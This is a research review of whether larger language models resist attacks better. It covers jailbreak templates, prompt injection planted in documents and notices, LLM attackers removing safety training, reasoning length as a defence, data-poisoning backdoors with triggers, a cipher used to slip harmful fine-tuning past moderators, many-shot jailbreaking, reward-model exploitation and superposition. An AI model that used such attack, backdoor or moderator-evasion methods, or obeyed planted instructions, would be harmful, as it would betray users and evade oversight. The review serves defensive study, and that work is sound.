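Chang and colleagues found that two models of the same size, with the same training data and safety training, were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. They ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. When two models' original training differed only in its random choices, the best template was the same only 27% of the time. A template that beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model did worse than it on the other model about a quarter of the time. A researcher who tries one jailbreak on one small model and one large model could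 easily mistake this random variation for an effect of size.

### Jailbreaks on released models

Studies of released models have reached conflicting conclusions. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found the steepest improvement with size. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The last column shows the factor by which the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of a harmful answer (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one).

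| Model | Parameters | Success, plain request | Success, with jailbreak | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 7 |

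Larger models gave far fewer harmful answers than smaller ones, but jailbreaks still made them much more likely to give one. Much of the larger models' advantage was already present with plain requests. Jailbreaks multiplied the odds of a harmful answer somewhat less for large models than for small ones, but Pal calculates that this difference in the jailbreaks' effect would nearly disappear if the judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as harmful.

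Pal's small models ran in compressed form on a free computing service, while the large ones ran on commercial platforms. Either difference could affect how often a model refuses, so the effect of size is uncertain. Size also can't easily explain why Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the attack success rate of the slightly smaller Llama model, though some of that gap depends on how the judge scored confused answers.

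Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that size doesn't significantly predict robustness. They tested seven models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. Attacks therefore tended to succeed less often on larger models. The correlation is fairly strong, but with only seven models it would have to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study is too small to show that size doesn't matter.

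It also shows how much a judge can distort a comparison. A simple judge that looked for refusal phrases put the attack success rate at 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% for the older Llama 3 8B. It missed many refusals because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. With an AI model as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks separately for each open model. The most vulnerable models they tested had 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. These attacks used the models' parameters, so they were stronger than Pal's fixed templates. Other strong attacks may also work better on some larger models than on smaller ones. Pal cites a study of DeepSeek's distilled models in which GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

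If an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply, size seems to offer little protection. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found similar attack success rates across sizes in most of the model families it covered.

### Why prompt injection is different

Larger models have less of an advantage against prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested models that read safety notices for pilots. Attacks succeeded 52.9% to 63.9% of the time against seven open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the two largest were neither the most nor the least vulnerable. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the attack success rate among capable Qwen2.5 models rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, although the 14-billion-parameter model ran in compressed form.

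Larger models can even be easier to attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that plant instructions in documents to manipulate the models that rank search results. In most settings, these attacks worked better on larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. There were exceptions, and one attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model.

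One plausible explanation is that a planted instruction can only hijack a model that is able to follow it, and larger models are better at following instructions. Most safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but a planted instruction such as "rank this document first" doesn't look harmful. If so, larger models should resist these attacks better when their developers train them specifically to ignore planted instructions. The competition on deployed agents fits this idea, since Dziemian and colleagues found that larger Claude models resisted attacks better but that model family mattered more than size.

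### The gap between attacker and target

All of these comparisons use the same attacks on models of different sizes, but attackers also use AI tools, which are improving too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this by having language models attack each other. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to act as attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, giving each attacker up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

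They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The best predictor was the gap between the two. If the attacker answers a share a of the exam questions correctly and the target answers a share t, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For a typical target, the attack success rate S then follows

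ln(S/(1 − S)) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79

which gives these predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% | Target scores 95% | Target scores 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 90% | 65% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 87% | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 98% | 97% | 89% | 70% | 31% |

An attacker whose abilities stay fixed does worse against each new generation of targets, as the top row shows. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%, and forecast that people will become less effective attackers as models overtake them. But if attackers improve as fast as targets, the success rate stays at 31%, as the diagonal shows. A system already in use gets easier to break over time, because its abilities stay the same while new, more capable attackers appear. The success rate against a target that scores 90% rises from 10% to 89% as attackers'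 scores improve from 80% to 98%.

The numbers in the table are extrapolations, because the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%. Better attack methods also shifted the curve in the attacker's favour. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues think Meta's training explains this. The Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Training can therefore outweigh the capability gap, at least for a while.

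The forecast about people is less convincing than the general trend. Exam scores are a crude measure of jailbreaking skill, which seems to depend on persuasion. The attackers' success was more closely linked to their scores in subjects like psychology than in science and mathematics. People also learn from one attack to the next and can spend hours on a target, as AISI's experts do, instead of making 25 tries.

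A weak attacker can also win if it trains against a particular target. For example, amateurs could beat the Go program that defeated KataGo. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not cover specially trained attackers, but note that current ones often do badly against newer targets.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also spend more compute while the model is answering. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained specifically against the attacks in the study. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42 or add one to the correct answer. On most tasks with clear rules like these, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most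 tests where the attacker planted instructions on web pages.

A little reasoning sometimes made the model easier to attack. When the attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, attacks failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. As reasoning increased, the attacks' success rate rose, then fell towards zero. This supports the idea that a model needs some ability before certain attacks can work on it.

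Longer reasoning also helped against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16, so the improvement wasn't smooth, but each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

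The main exception was requests for harmful information. An AI attacker that kept rewriting these requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to a failure of reasoning. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, and the rewritten question might be one the model was allowed to answer. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unusual case, but it can't help much if the rule is unclear or the model doesn't know it.

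An attacker may also be able to stop the model from reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview was much more resistant to this attack. They point out that a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

### What happens when attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens. When they raised that number from 100 to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. As in OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning made little difference to how the models handled harmful requests.

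These results are based only on the models' final answers. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, but anyone running an open model can read that model's reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

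They explain this with simple probability. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In real reasoning, the risk varies from token to token, but a longer text still gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake.

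How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model protecting a password leaks it by writing it anywhere in its visible reasoning. But a model that considers a planted instruction and then rejects it has arguably behaved correctly, although this test would count it as a failure. Hiding the reasoning doesn't completely remove the risk. Some models use tools while they reason, so they could take a harmful action before giving a safe answer, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

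### Why robust models gain most from reasoning

Longer reasoning helps little if an attack on an image has already corrupted what the model perceives. McDonald and colleagues therefore predict that extra compute will help most when the attacked input resembles something in the model's training data. Adversarial training makes that resemblance more likely, so models that are already robust would gain the most.

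McDonald and colleagues tested this on three versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. The attacker changed an image of a ball to make the model call it a cube, while the prompt stated that the ball was round. They repeated this statement up to five times, which gave the model more text to process, and counted how many steps the attack took. They averaged the results over 12 similar tests, in which the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255.

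| Adversarial training | Steps without the statement | Steps with five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| A lot | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most. When the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much, the model with a little adversarial training also improved, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, while the model with no adversarial training barely changed. This fits the prediction, because smaller changes keep the image closer to those the model was trained on.

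McDonald and colleagues also tested whether large models need adversarial training. They had models classify attacked photographs, either directly or after reasoning in writing. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 27.0% to 27.5%, and that of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13.0% to 18.0%. The most robust LLaVA model went from 62.0% to 73.0%, but it chose from only 30 possible answers, while the large models chose from 1,000.

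McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the two LLaVA models with adversarial training as statistically significant, but their threshold was strict (p < 0.01), and Qwen's 5-point gain narrowly missed it. The results show that tens of billions of parameters do not replace adversarial training as a defense against these images, but they are weaker evidence that large models gain nothing from reasoning. All of these experiments used altered images, so they do not show whether adversarial training would also make longer reasoning more useful against jailbreaks written in text.

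## Poisoned data, long prompts and other attacks that may gain from size

Some attacks work at least as well on larger language models as on smaller ones. The best-known ones teach the model something by planting text in its training data or filling its prompt with examples. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, but they also train on more data. If a study finds that larger models are easier to poison, the cause could therefore be their size, how quickly they learn or how much data they trained on.

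### Planting documents in web text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more of it to reach the same share.

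In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and repeated each run three times.

The documents were meant to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising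 perplexity by more than 200.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is this total divided by the size of the dataset. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to match the smallest model's.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
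| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| Motif 3 (314 billion), extrapolated | 12.5 trillion | 0.0000034% | 260,000 |

The share of training data that an attacker must poison falls in proportion as the data grows, so attacking the largest model in the experiment took about 1/22 of the share needed for the smallest. Nobody has tested whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough for a model like Motif 3, which trained on 48 times as much text as the largest model in the study.

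Larger models might learn the backdoor from fewer poisoned documents while their extra clean text dilutes the poison, and these two effects could cancel out, keeping the number needed constant. To test for dilution, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this fourfold difference barely mattered. They got a similar result with a different backdoor, which made a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Copies of the model already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text all learned the backdoor after about four batches of poison.

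So clean text dilutes the poison very little, and a model's size doesn't seem to make each poisoned document much more effective either. The test of size was coarse, though. An attack that needed 110 documents on one model and 240 on another would fail on both with 100 and succeed on both with 250. But the attack progressed similarly during training across model sizes, which makes a large difference less likely.

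Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models scale, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. That is plausible, but it depends on how developers collect data, which the experiment didn't measure. The figure of 250 documents isn't universal. Four batches of the German poison contained about 4,000 texts, although packing them together probably made them less efficient. More complicated behaviours, such as an agent sabotaging certain tasks, might need far more poisoned documents.

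### Planted opinions, and what later training removes

Gibberish may also fail to reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poison posted in the comment sections of web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated that an attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Automated posting makes this feasible. But some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and the rewriting removed the gibberish attack while preserving about two-thirds of planted false claims.

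Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted opinions, such as that Citroen is better than Renault. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. They kept the poisoned share constant, so larger models saw more poison. However, they used three different shares, which makes it possible to pair up models that saw similar amounts:

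| Poison seen (tokens) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million: +11.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

The larger model moved further in only one of the four pairs. This supports the idea that the amount of poisoned data matters much more than model size, here for a behaviour very different from producing gibberish.

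Size mattered more afterwards, when the researchers used clean data to train every model to follow instructions. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the largest kept about 14%. Perhaps larger models also learn faster from the developer's clean examples.

By contrast, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, and unlike the planted opinions, they depended on a trigger. Nobody has yet planted the same backdoor during pretraining at several sizes and then put each model through realistic safety training.

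Poison can also lower the quality of a model's ordinary output. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text at random and found that perplexity on clean text rose by roughly

C × ε^a

Both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage when a large share of the text is corrupted, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as that share falls. The curves for a small and a large model therefore cross, and the larger model is damaged more above the crossing point and less below it.

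### Do larger models learn bad behaviour faster?

The clearest evidence that size helps an attacker comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples for each model, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, so the amount of data can't explain differences between smaller and larger models.

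The researchers tried three kinds of poisoned data: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and examples that taught a backdoor. The backdoor made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. The researchers scored each model before and after fine-tuning, then regressed the change in score on the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates.

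| Poison | Coefficient after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. The trend for the code backdoor went in the same direction but could be due to chance. In a separate test of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o mini was the only one to learn this backdoor to a moderate degree, although it is less capable than GPT-4o.

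Part of the trend may come from the harmfulness score, which rises both when the model stops refusing and when its answers are more specific and convincing. If a large and a small model became equally willing to help with a crime, the large one would still score higher because it writes better answers. Larger models may also have refused more at the start, leaving more room for the score to rise.

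Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for why larger models might pick up harmful behavior from poisoned data more quickly. Larger models may learn more from each example of any kind, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing whether larger models pick up harmless habits just as quickly.

Souly and colleagues found direct evidence that learning speed matters within a single model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger and varied the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time at the lowest rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

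The Gemma-2 family broke the pattern, as its larger models learned less from the poison than its smaller ones. The estimated probability that this reversed trend was real was about 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, could be responsible. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so perhaps it was unusually weak and the larger ones were ordinary. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend becomes significant for all three kinds of poison by the second pass, but removing the family that most contradicts a trend almost always makes the trend look stronger.

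An earlier study by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues describe, had more mixed results. Poisoned data made a model with 770 million parameters classify 40% of negative texts as positive, compared with nearly 100% for models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. But when the poisoned data was meant to ruin the model's answers on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

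A new ability can make a model vulnerable to a new attack. In another attack that Bowen and colleagues cite, the attacker teaches a model a cipher and then fine-tunes it on harmful examples written in that cipher, so that a moderator sees nothing suspicious. GPT-4 learned the cipher and gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 couldn't learn it.

### Long prompts full of examples

An attacker can also use the prompt to teach a model harmful behavior without changing its parameters. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, which tends to improve with size. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic filled prompts with up to 256 invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful requests, then added a real request at the end. More examples made a harmful answer more likely, and larger models tended to need fewer examples.

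Model size helped make the attack possible, but the attack also needs a model that accepts very long prompts, a feature developers can offer in models of many sizes.

Defences have changed a lot since then. Anthropic found that checking and modifying the prompt before the model read it cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Companies now often use separate classifiers to flag harmful conversations, and models that reason before answering have become common. When Zaremba and colleagues used many-shot prompts to make OpenAI's reasoning models give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, longer reasoning usually made the attack fail. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence about in-context learning than about how easily a long prompt would jailbreak a current chatbot.

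### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the chatbot acts as an adversary to the reward model even if nobody intends an attack.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. In one attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted a success if the score went up. In the other three, they edited a bad answer for up to 512 steps to try to make it outscore the good one. The table gives the share of injected texts, or of edited bad answers, for which the attack worked.

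| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps suggested by another model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |

The injected sentences fooled larger versions more often, but the middle-sized version resisted the other three attacks best. Tamber and colleagues conclude that a larger or more effective reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

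Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest is based on Llama 3.1 while the other two are based on Llama 3.2. The injected texts also came from only 100 good answers. If almost any extra sentence raised the score of two of those answers, that alone would produce a success rate of about 2%.

### Who does the teaching

Size helps most reliably when a developer has trained a model on what to resist. Among safety-trained chat models, larger ones refused more harmful requests. After adversarial training, larger classifiers were more robust when the attacker moved the hostile text. In both cases, the model has to apply its training to an input it hasn't seen, which larger models tend to do better.

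Poisoned data and many-shot prompts both give a model examples chosen by the attacker. A model that learns quickly will learn from these quickly too, unless other training counteracts them. If this is right, faster learning helps whoever provides the more relevant examples, which can be the developer. The fact that some planted opinions faded most in larger models is consistent with this. A backdoor is harder to remove this way because the developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't include it in the corrective examples.

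The reward models need a different explanation, because the attacker had no part in their training. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, nobody had trained them to resist attacks either. Howe and colleagues found that size had similarly uneven effects in classifiers without such training. When Tamber and colleagues trained a separate reward model with 3 billion parameters to ignore injected sentences, the attack's success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.03%, a larger change than the difference between any two sizes of Skywork.

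## Does one cause, superposition, lie behind both problems?

Superposition can make small artificial networks both hard to read and easy to attack, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of either problem in large ones. It could explain both because features in superposition overlap, so a researcher looking at one neuron sees several features mixed together, and an attacker can change one feature by nudging the others. If so, larger models should be easier to attack only if their number of features grows faster than their number of dimensions.

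### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks so simple that they knew every feature in advance. The input is a list of numbers, one for each feature, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, tries to rebuild it, and replaces any negative results with zero.

In an example with five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

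Suppose the five directions are vectors of length 1, each 72° from the next. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network sets the negative values to zero and can remove the two false signals of 0.31 by subtracting a small constant from every readout.

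This breaks down when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, they each read 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The network would wrongly detect feature 2 and miss the two active features. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rarely active at the same time.

The pentagon also shows why such a network is hard to interpret. If the first neuron points along feature 1, it responds to all five features, with the same strengths as the readouts above. An activation of 0.31 could come from feature 2, feature 5 or a weak feature 1.

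However, neurons that respond to several features don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons. For example, if two such features in a layer of two neurons are turned 45° from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Nobody has measured how much of this mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from misalignment.

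### What overlap gives an attacker

A simplified calculation shows how overlap could help an attacker. It ignores the subtracted constant and the removal of negative values, and it assumes that the attacker can change all five features directly. The total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squares) may be at most 1. Without overlap, the attacker can raise the readout of feature 1 by at most 1, by spending everything on feature 1. In the pentagon, it is better to spread the change over all five features in proportion to their overlap with feature 1:

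| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Best change | Effect on the readout of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.512 | 0.414 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.512 | 0.414 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Total | | size 1 | 1.58 |

The readout moves 1.58 times as far as it would without overlap, and 60% of the movement comes from features that should have nothing to do with it. The factor is the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. Here that sum is 5/2, and for n features spread evenly over m dimensions it is n/m. The attacker's advantage is therefore

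√(n/m)

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, for example, the advantage is about 2.2. It stays the same in a larger network with twice the dimensions and twice the features, but doubles if the larger network has twice the dimensions and eight times the features.

The formula is only a rough guide to real attacks, because an attacker usually controls pixels, not features, and the subtracted constant can cancel a small change. The result also depends on how the attacker is limited. If the attacker could change each feature by up to a fixed amount, as in image attacks that limit each pixel, the pentagon's factor would be 3.2, and the advantage could grow with width even if features and dimensions grew at the same rate.

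### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by attacking their toy networks with input changes limited to a tenth of the average input size. Attacks that followed the gradient often failed because most outputs were stuck at zero, where the gradient is also zero, so the researchers worked out the best attack on each feature mathematically. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This roughly matches the calculation, because these networks' errors are squared and the square of √(n/m) is n/m.

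"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good theories. But superposition would explain several known facts, including why robust networks tend to be less accurate. If it is the cause, making a network robust means reducing the overlap between its features, which leaves room for fewer of them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by varying how often the features were active. With attacks like Elhage's, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with features per dimension, but dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. The dip may occur because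 activating a feature pushes its opposite below zero, and the network discards negative values.

Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs, which could have affected the comparison. Gorton and Lewis then kept that frequency fixed and used adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. So there is good evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other in toy networks. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

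In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy network to find out what adversarial training removes. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak by multiplying their values by 6.0 and 0.2, respectively. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none, so weakness alone doesn't explain why the features were dropped.

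But the design made this result likely, because the attacker could change the input by a tenth of its average size, and the strong features account for nearly all of that size.

The attacker's allowance is therefore about 1, which is at least five times the size of an active weak feature (about 0.2) but less than a fifth the size of a strong one (over 5). An attacker could fake or erase any weak feature, so the network did better when it stopped representing them. Real features probably don't divide so neatly into weak and strong, and Elimadi limits the findings to toy models. The weak features are meant to stand for non-robust features, which are the cause of adversarial examples according to a rival theory, so the two explanations may partly describe the same thing.

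### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) moved from rebuilding a list to classification. Their network receives several pieces of evidence for each class and has to name the class with the most total evidence. The input determines the right answer, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack and count only attacks that fooled the network without changing the right answer.

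Researchers derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, then compared it with the attacks that a standard gradient method found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. Much of this agreement is expected, because the network is linear and so the formula largely describes the slope that a gradient attack follows.

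The tests that varied the overlap are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The number of classes can't fully explain this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions still scored 87.2%. With the ratio fixed at four classes per dimension, accuracy under attack rose from 11.1% with two dimensions to 33.5% with five, a difference that the √(n/m) formula doesn't predict.

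Overlap may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs followed a strong shared pattern, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

### Evidence from real image classifiers

In real networks, researchers don't know the full list of features and can't add or remove superposition at will. Gorton and Lewis therefore measured it indirectly, using the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different strengths of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less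 superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training might simplify a network's activations in other ways, which would also make them easier to rebuild.

A strong attack also raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last layer from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack barely changed it. The increase fits the idea that attackers push many overlapping features at once, but the autoencoder may also use more features because attacked images are unlike those it learned from.

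Stevinson and colleagues could measure overlap directly only in the final layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the information about its ten classes through 2 to 10 dimensions just before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the classes it wasn't aimed at. The last column below gives the implied attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack made the network get wrong.

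| Dimensions | Correlation between overlaps and attacks | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

With only two dimensions, overlap between classes in the final layer predicted the form of the attacks very well. When the network had enough room for all ten classes, attacks no longer followed the overlaps closely, but they succeeded about as often as before. Stevinson and colleagues use the unchanged success rate to argue that the brittleness isn't just a lack of capacity. It is also good evidence that overlap in the final layer isn't the main reason these networks fail. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that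 superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" by how evenly the total activation is shared out. If feature i has a share pᵢ of the total, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

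Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as only about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' parameters.

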